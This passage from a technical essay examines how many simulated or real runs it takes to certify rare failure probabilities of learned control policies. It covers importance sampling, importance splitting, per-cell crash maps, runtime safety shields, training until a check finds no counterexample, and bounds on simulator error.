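A safety requirement usually sets only an upper limit on p, and showing that p is below that limit takes far fewer runs than estimating p to within a relative margin. If p is 0.0001 and the limit is 0.001, the policy has about a 74% chance of completing the required 2,995 drives without a failure. Estimating p to within 10% would take about 3.8 million drives, even by the normal approximation. On this view, a 10% relative margin is the wrong requirement for a release decision, because it uses most of the runs to locate p within a range where every value is acceptable and limits overestimates as strictly as underestimates.

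The argument is convincing when the only question is whether to release one policy, but it doesn't cover comparisons. He and colleagues report that their training method reduces failure rates by 59–67% for walking and object handling, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for models that turn images and instructions into actions. Two upper bounds can't establish such a reduction, since both failure rates might be far below their bounds. If failures are rare, a 60% reduction can be distinguished from random variation at the 95% level after the old policy has failed about 15 times, while an 8% reduction requires more than a thousand failures. An upper bound is also not enough for a team that wants to predict how many crashes a fleet will have, or to use p in a larger risk calculation.

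A tester can also ask for an upper bound that isn't much higher than p. If the test stops at the tenth failure, after N runs, the 95% upper bound is about 15.7/N, or 1.57 times the observed failure rate. With p = 0.0001, the test takes about 100,000 drives on average.

Even an upper bound is hard to obtain when the limit is very strict. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, and no sound method that draws ordinary runs can avoid this. The remaining option is to change how the simulator produces failures.

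### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Let P be the original probability of a run and q its probability in the altered simulator. Each failed run counts as W = P/q failures instead of one, and the estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs, n. Each possible failing run contributes q · P/q = P to the average of the estimate, so that average is the sum of P over all failing runs, which is the failure probability p. This requires q to be positive for every run that can fail.

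Suppose a car has a brake fault in one drive out of 1,000, crashes in 10% of the drives with a fault, and never crashes otherwise. Then the crash probability p is 0.0001. If the tester simulates a fault in half of the drives, 5% of the test drives end in a crash. Each crash has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which equals p. By the normal approximation, a 10% relative margin takes about 7,300 drives, compared with 3.8 million if faults are simulated at their normal rate.

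The error guarantee is harder to prove because a weighted run is no longer a yes/no trial, so Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply in general. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the weights are bounded. If the tester knows that no crash can have a weight above 0.002, the inequality requires 73,778 drives for ε = 0.00001, which is 10% of p. But if the tester can't rule out crashes without a brake fault, which would have weight 0.999/0.5, or about 2, it requires 74 billion drives, four times as many as without importance sampling.

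A bound that uses the observed variance does better. *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) uses one in which the largest possible weight affects only a term that shrinks as 1/n. With this bound, the brake example takes about 20,000 drives if the tester can rule out crashes without a fault, and about 2.7 million otherwise.

This caution is justified. Suppose one in 100,000 drives without a fault does crash. In about 96% of tests with 7,300 drives, the tester sees no such crash, and the estimates are about 9% too low on average. In the rest, one crash adds about 0.00027 to the estimate, more than twice the true p. The tester can't detect the problem from the observed variance in the first case, because the runs that would have increased it are missing.

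*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims to prove an upper bound on the failure probability. It first searches for starting states from which a system is likely to fail, then samples from a mixture that draws those states more often. The mixture bounds the importance weights. If a share λ of the runs still comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

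He and colleagues similarly mix a uniform distribution into the scenarios that a trained network rates as risky. Their correction uses only the probabilities of the scenarios, so the policy can remain a black box. But they warn that weights can still become large, especially if the tester changes the disturbances at every step, because the weight of a run is then a product of many ratios. If each ratio is at most 2, the weight can reach about a million in 20 steps.

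If the simulator draws from continuous distributions, the weights may have no upper limit and the estimate can have infinite variance. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the altered distribution so that the variance is finite, but they caution that this alone doesn't make the estimate stable with a limited number of runs.

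The randomness can also come from the policy itself. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often an AI agent's random choices lead to a rare event. They change the model's weights to make the event more common, but limit the change to keep the estimate stable. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Ordinary sampling would need about 384 billion runs to estimate a probability that low to within 10%. They compared their results with independent estimates of the same probabilities, a check that a tester usually can't make for a new policy.

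### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities unchanged and restarts runs that come close to failure. The tester chooses a score that measures danger, such as the distance to the nearest car, and divides it into levels. The simulator records the share of runs that reach the first level and saves their states at that point. It then starts new runs from the saved states, records the share that reach the second level, and repeats this up to the last level, which is a crash. The estimate of p is the product of these shares.

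With four levels, each reached from the one before with probability 0.1, p is 0.0001. If the shares were independent, a 10% relative margin would take about 14,000 partial runs per level, or about 55,000 in total, compared with 3.8 million complete drives without splitting. The tester needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, but doesn't need the probabilities of individual runs. The simulation must also have enough randomness after each restart. If only the starting state is random, every copy of a saved run continues in the same way, and splitting gains nothing.

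The shares are not fully independent in practice, because runs that start from the same saved state have a common history. The number of crashes at the end therefore doesn't follow a binomial distribution, and its variance depends on how much the probability of a crash differs between saved states. A poor score increases this variance. For example, a score based on the distance to the nearest car doesn't reflect the risk of a crash caused by a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Few saved states then lead to this kind of crash, so most tests miss it and underestimate p, while an occasional test greatly overestimates it.

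In 2018, Jegourel and colleagues explained that they worked on ordinary sampling because rare-event methods require either full knowledge of the system's probability distribution or an accurate score, and their error bounds remain approximate. Bounded weights now make it possible to prove an error bound for importance sampling, but the proof can require hundreds of times more runs than the estimate, as the brake example shows.

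## What the guarantee costs and covers when the policy was learned

The crash probability of a driving policy depends on where its drives begin. If the simulator picks one of 500 starting places at random, 299 drives without a crash show with 95% confidence that p, the average crash probability over those places, is below 0.01. Four of the places could still make a crash certain, because p would be only 0.008 if the other 496 never led to one. With a trained network, the tester usually can't tell from the code which places are dangerous, and may therefore want a separate probability for each one, which takes 500 times as many drives.

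### A crash map for a racetrack

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, produced maps of this kind for Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle moves over a grid with walls towards a goal line. At each step, the policy picks one of nine accelerations, which change the horizontal and vertical speed by at most one unit each. With probability 0.2, the chosen acceleration has no effect and the vehicle keeps its old speed, as if the road were slippery. A drive fails if the vehicle hits a wall or leaves the grid.

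Deep statistical model checking is ordinary statistical model checking in which a neural network, treated as a black box, chooses the actions. If the network picks an action the model does not allow in that state, the run moves to a "stalled" state so the tester can see the mistake. The state has to contain everything the network takes as input, so a network that steers by camera images would need an additional program to produce an image from each state. Gros and colleagues leave that to future work.

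Their networks are small, with 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Gros and colleagues trained them with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing, and chose these values because they made training work well. The training reward therefore doesn't measure safety, and the crash probability has to be tested separately.

For each cell of three tracks, the statistical model checker MODES estimated the probability that a drive starting there at zero speed would crash, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Most estimates on the smallest track were below 0.1, but significant parts of the other two had estimates above 0.5.

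The maps also revealed faults that the training curves did not. On one track, the average reward and the overall probability of reaching the goal both rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but in an area near the start, that probability fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network that had always started its training drives on the starting line never learned to use the upper half of the ring, because its first successful drive happened to take the lower route.

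### What each start cell adds

Gros and colleagues don't say which statistical rule determined their number of runs. It may have been Chen's rule, which was the earlier default in MODES and takes between 489 and about 18,440 runs at these settings. It can't have been a fixed Hoeffding plan, because the number of runs varied from cell to cell.

Policies whose results varied more needed more test runs. A barely trained network crashes almost every time and a well-trained one almost never does, so both need few runs. Networks in between took the most. A simple hand-written controller also needed more runs than the trained network because its results varied more.

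The number of runs per cell barely rose with the size of the model. Gros and colleagues enlarged one track by replacing every cell with a square of N² cells, which gave the model almost 150 million states at N = 5. The time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map, because the drives became longer. At N = 5 there were also 25 times as many cells, so a complete map took much longer to compute. The scaling study took 158,377 hours of processing time, or about 18 years on one processor.

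A complete map also raises the question of what the 95% applies to. Suppose the track has 500 cells and the tester uses a sound method with δ = 0.05 for each. Every estimate is then reliable on its own, but as many as 25 of them could be off by more than 0.01 on average. If the tester wants the whole map to be correct with 95% confidence, each cell gets a 500th of δ, or 0.0001. The cost then depends on the method and the question:

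| Test of each cell | Runs per cell | Runs for 500 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.01, Hoeffding, δ = 0.05 per cell | 18,445 | 9.2 million |
| Estimate within 0.01, Hoeffding, δ = 0.05 for the map | 49,518 | 24.8 million |
| Upper bound below 0.01, exact, no crashes, δ = 0.05 for the map | 917 | 459,000 |

The last row is for a narrower question and applies only if every drive is clean. For a tester with that question, the exact calculation needs about 1/54 as many runs as the row above.

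A tester can also produce crash maps during training and start more training drives in the areas where the network does badly. Gros and colleagues used such evaluation stages in earlier work. Rough estimates are enough here, because an error only sends some training drives to the wrong area. With ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, a fixed Clopper-Pearson plan takes 290 runs per cell, or 145,000 for a map of 500 cells. The finished policy still needs a test on new runs, because the earlier results influenced its training.

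### A safety check before every action

Some systems estimate a failure probability while the policy is running, before each action. A check called a shield can then override the policy's choice if the estimated risk is too high. The number of samples per estimate matters much more here, because a drive with 100 decisions needs 100 estimates.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid danger. At each step t, the first policy proposes an action. A shield estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below a limit ε_t, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The limits add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole episode. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, an even split gives each step a limit of 0.0001. Goodall and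 Belardinelli consider an even split too cautious in most cases, and describe a running budget from which the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

In one version of RECREG, the system doesn't know the transition probabilities and estimates them from experience. The estimated risk then has two sources of error, the learned model and the sampling of paths from it. The proof sets aside a margin ε′ for both, and the shield allows an action only if the estimate is at most ε_t − ε′. Half of the margin is for sampling, so Hoeffding's bound gives

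m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/ε′²

for the number of sampled paths m. The other half is for the model. The proof assumes that, for every state and action, the learned distribution over next states is within ε′/H of the true one, where H is the number of steps that the shield looks ahead. The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

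The half of ε′ reserved for model error is too small. With H = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, the learned model may be off by 0.0001 per step. If the true probability of an accident is 0.0001 in every step and the learned model's value is 0, the true risk over 100 steps is 0.00995 and the estimated risk is 0. The difference is almost all of ε′, although the proof limits it to half. The proof gets one half by averaging over paths of every length up to H, but the risk depends on paths of the full length. Subtracting 1.5ε′ instead of ε′ would repair the guarantee, as would halving the permitted model error.

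The experiments use far fewer paths than the proof requires. For the video game Seaquest and several simulated robots, Goodall and Belardinelli list ε′ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and 512 paths per check, but the proof requires 105,967. For a set of smaller games, they list ε′ = 0.0005, δ = 0.0001 and 8,124 paths, but the proof requires about 79 million. Their speed measurements show that sampling the required number would be slow. With 10,000 paths per check, a small Pacman game ran at about 27 steps per second, or roughly 270,000 paths per second. At that rate, 79 million paths would take about five minutes per move. Even if the learned model were perfect and the whole margin could be allowed for sampling error, a margin of 0.001 at δ = 0.05 would require 1,844,440 paths, or about seven seconds per move. On all four games for which they report speeds, computing the risk exactly from the learned model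 was 9 to 14 times faster than sampling 10,000 paths.

An exact binomial bound would close most of this gap. The Seaquest shield has a limit of 0.01 and lets an action through if at most five of the 512 paths are unsafe. With five unsafe paths, the 99% upper bound for the risk is about 0.025, which is above the limit. If the shield required all the paths to be safe, 459 would be enough to put the risk below 0.01 with 99% confidence. But it would also interfere more often. With 512 paths, an action with a true risk of 0.002 would pass this stricter check only about 36% of the time.

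These figures apply to a single check. The proof adds up the error probabilities of all the checks in an episode, and with δ = 0.01 the sum reaches 1 after 100 steps, while an episode of Seaquest can last 27,000. The limit of 0.01 per step also adds up to 1 after 100 steps, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing ε_t freely gives up the formal guarantee. The shield may still be useful. In one Seaquest task it reduced the violation rate by a factor of about seven relative to an unshielded policy, and in another it reduced the rate by about a sixth.

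A better sampling method would not remove the error of the learned model. One of the small games has a data buffer with 20 states and two actions. With ε′ = 0.0005 and H = 5, the learned probabilities must be within 0.0001 of the true ones. By the formula in the proof, this takes more than five billion visits to each state-action pair. That formula is loose, but by a normal approximation, estimating a probability of 0.7 to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence still takes about 80 million samples.

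The Pacman results suggest how much it helps to know the transition probabilities. The game has 8,124 states, and the goal was to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes. RECREG avoided it in 99.7% of episodes with the true probabilities and in 98.4% with learned ones, but in the second case it earned almost no reward. A version that learned the risk directly, without a model, avoided the ghost in only 89.4%.

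### Training until the test finds no failure

A tester can also make the statistical check part of the training loop. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines the check with an evolutionary strategy, which makes small random changes to a network's weights and then moves the weights in the direction that improves the results. The check draws random scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and tests whether the policy breaks a requirement in any of them. The requirements can cover safety, a minimum reward, and tolerance of faults in sensors and actuators. Any failed scenarios, called counterexamples, go back into training. The loop ends when a check finds none, which certifies with confidence at least 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε.

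For a single fixed policy, this is the familiar zero-failure test, which takes 299 clean runs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Bad candidates take far fewer unless they are nearly good enough. For example, a policy that fails in 10% of its runs produces its first counterexample after ten runs on average.

The theorem behind the certificate covers one call to the check, but a training loop calls it many times. Suppose 20 successive candidates all have p just above 0.01, and each goes through a new test of 299 runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The candidates should improve from round to round, which lowers this figure, but the guarantee must hold even if they don't. Dividing δ among the rounds solves the problem, much as it does for repeated looks at one policy. If the shares are proportional to 1/i², the 20th round needs 944 clean runs instead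 of 299.

Curcio and colleagues report results for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure that is among the hardest standard tasks of its kind. Their policy received a certificate for a total reward of at least 12,240. The certificate allows falls with a probability of up to ε, and these could all come from a small set of starting states, so it is weaker than their claim that it guarantees the figure never falls, whatever its starting state. They also tested policies from a public collection, none of which had been trained against such a check, and found that these generally failed to meet any safety guarantee.

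### When the simulator is wrong

These tests run entirely in a simulator or a learned model, so the guarantee applies to p in that model. The real failure probability can differ, and more simulated runs do not reduce the difference.

The possible difference grows with the length of a run. Suppose that in every state, the simulator's distribution over next states is within α of the real one in total variation distance. The simulated and the real vehicle can then be paired so that, as long as they are in the same state, they take the same next step with probability at least 1 − α. They stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − α)^H. The two failure probabilities can only differ because of runs in which the vehicles separate, so the difference is at most

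1 − (1 − α)^H ≤ αH.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove the simpler form αH for the distributions over paths. The table gives the largest possible difference:

| Error per step (α) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

An error of 0.001 per step can move p by nearly 0.1 over 100 steps, which is nearly ten times the margin of 0.01 in the driving example. For example, a tyre might burst with probability 0.001 in each step and always cause a crash, but be missing from the simulator. The tester could then watch a million simulated drives without a crash and correctly conclude that the simulated p is below 0.000003, while the real p is about 0.095.

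This is a worst case. Real simulators arguably rarely behave so badly, because their errors partly cancel and many concern states in which a small deviation does no harm, but a tester who relies on this needs evidence for it. Gros and colleagues tested one kind of deviation directly by raising the probability of a failed acceleration from 0.2 to 0.5 without retraining the network. The general bound is useless for a change this large, since 0.3 per step adds up to more than 1 after four steps. In the new runs, the network still came close to the best possible policy near the goal line but fell well short of it elsewhere. Repeating a test under several plausible conditions is a sensible way to look for such weaknesses, although it covers only the conditions the tester thinks of.

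Measuring the simulator's error can take more real data than testing the policy directly. If a team divides its limit of 0.01 equally between the simulated failure probability and the simulator's error, it needs 598 clean simulated drives to bound the failure probability at 0.005. Keeping the simulator's error within the other 0.005 over a 100-step drive requires an α of at most 0.00005. To show with 95% confidence that even one kind of event, such as a burst tyre, has a probability below 0.00005 per step, the team must observe 59,914 real steps without it. A direct test takes 299 clean real drives, or 29,900 steps, and doesn't depend on a simulator. However, the team can reuse a validated simulator. If the error bound holds for every state and action, it also applies to any later policy, while the real drives support a claim only about the policy tested.

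### Choosing a policy and changing it afterwards

Training usually produces many versions of a policy, and a team that tests all of them and releases the one with the best record has to account for that selection. One way is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each candidate gets 0.0025, and showing that a candidate has p below 0.01 takes 597 clean runs instead of 299. All 20 statements then hold together with 95% confidence, so the team can pick any candidate that passed. For estimates to within 0.01, the number of runs required by Hoeffding's inequality rises from 18,445 to 33,424 per candidate.

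Testing every candidate this way takes up to 11,940 runs. Choosing first and testing afterwards takes fewer runs. The team could give each candidate 100 runs, pick the best, and test it with 299 new runs, for a total of 2,299. If the chosen policy fails the final test, the team can't test the next one with the same δ. To allow for a second attempt, it has to reserve part of δ before starting the first.

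A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. The racetrack network became worse near the start after 20,000 more training episodes, which shows why a team can't carry a result over to a retrained version, even when the average reward has gone up. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test after retraining.

The team can sometimes reuse old runs after retraining. If the policy chooses among a few separate actions, as in Racetrack, they can feed the recorded states to the new network and compare its choices with the old ones. A run in which the two networks agree at every step is also a valid run of the new network, so only the others need repeating. This works only if the recorded runs played no part in the retraining. It rarely helps when the policy's outputs are continuous, such as a steering angle, because two versions will almost never agree exactly.

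### When Hoeffding's bound is good enough

The choice of method may hardly matter for a single crash probability in a fast simulator. In the racetrack study, one call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. If a drive takes 30 steps and the network accounts for most of the time, 18,445 drives take 9 to 37 minutes on one processor and less than a minute on 50. An engineer could easily spend longer setting up and checking a sequential method, whereas Hoeffding's bound is hard to program incorrectly. Refining the statistics also makes little sense when errors in the simulator could change p by several times the margin.

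This argument fails once a project needs many probabilities or very small ones. At 37 minutes per cell, a map of 500 cells takes almost 13 days on one processor. A shield has to finish each estimate before the vehicle can act. The gap between Hoeffding's bound and the exact calculation also grows as the limit gets stricter.

It also fails for real machines, where each run takes a person's time and wears out equipment. The Toyota team planned 50 runs for each test on real robots. If none of them fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 17.3% with Hoeffding's bound and 5.8% with the exact calculation. Reaching 5.8% with Hoeffding's bound would take about 440 runs without a failure.
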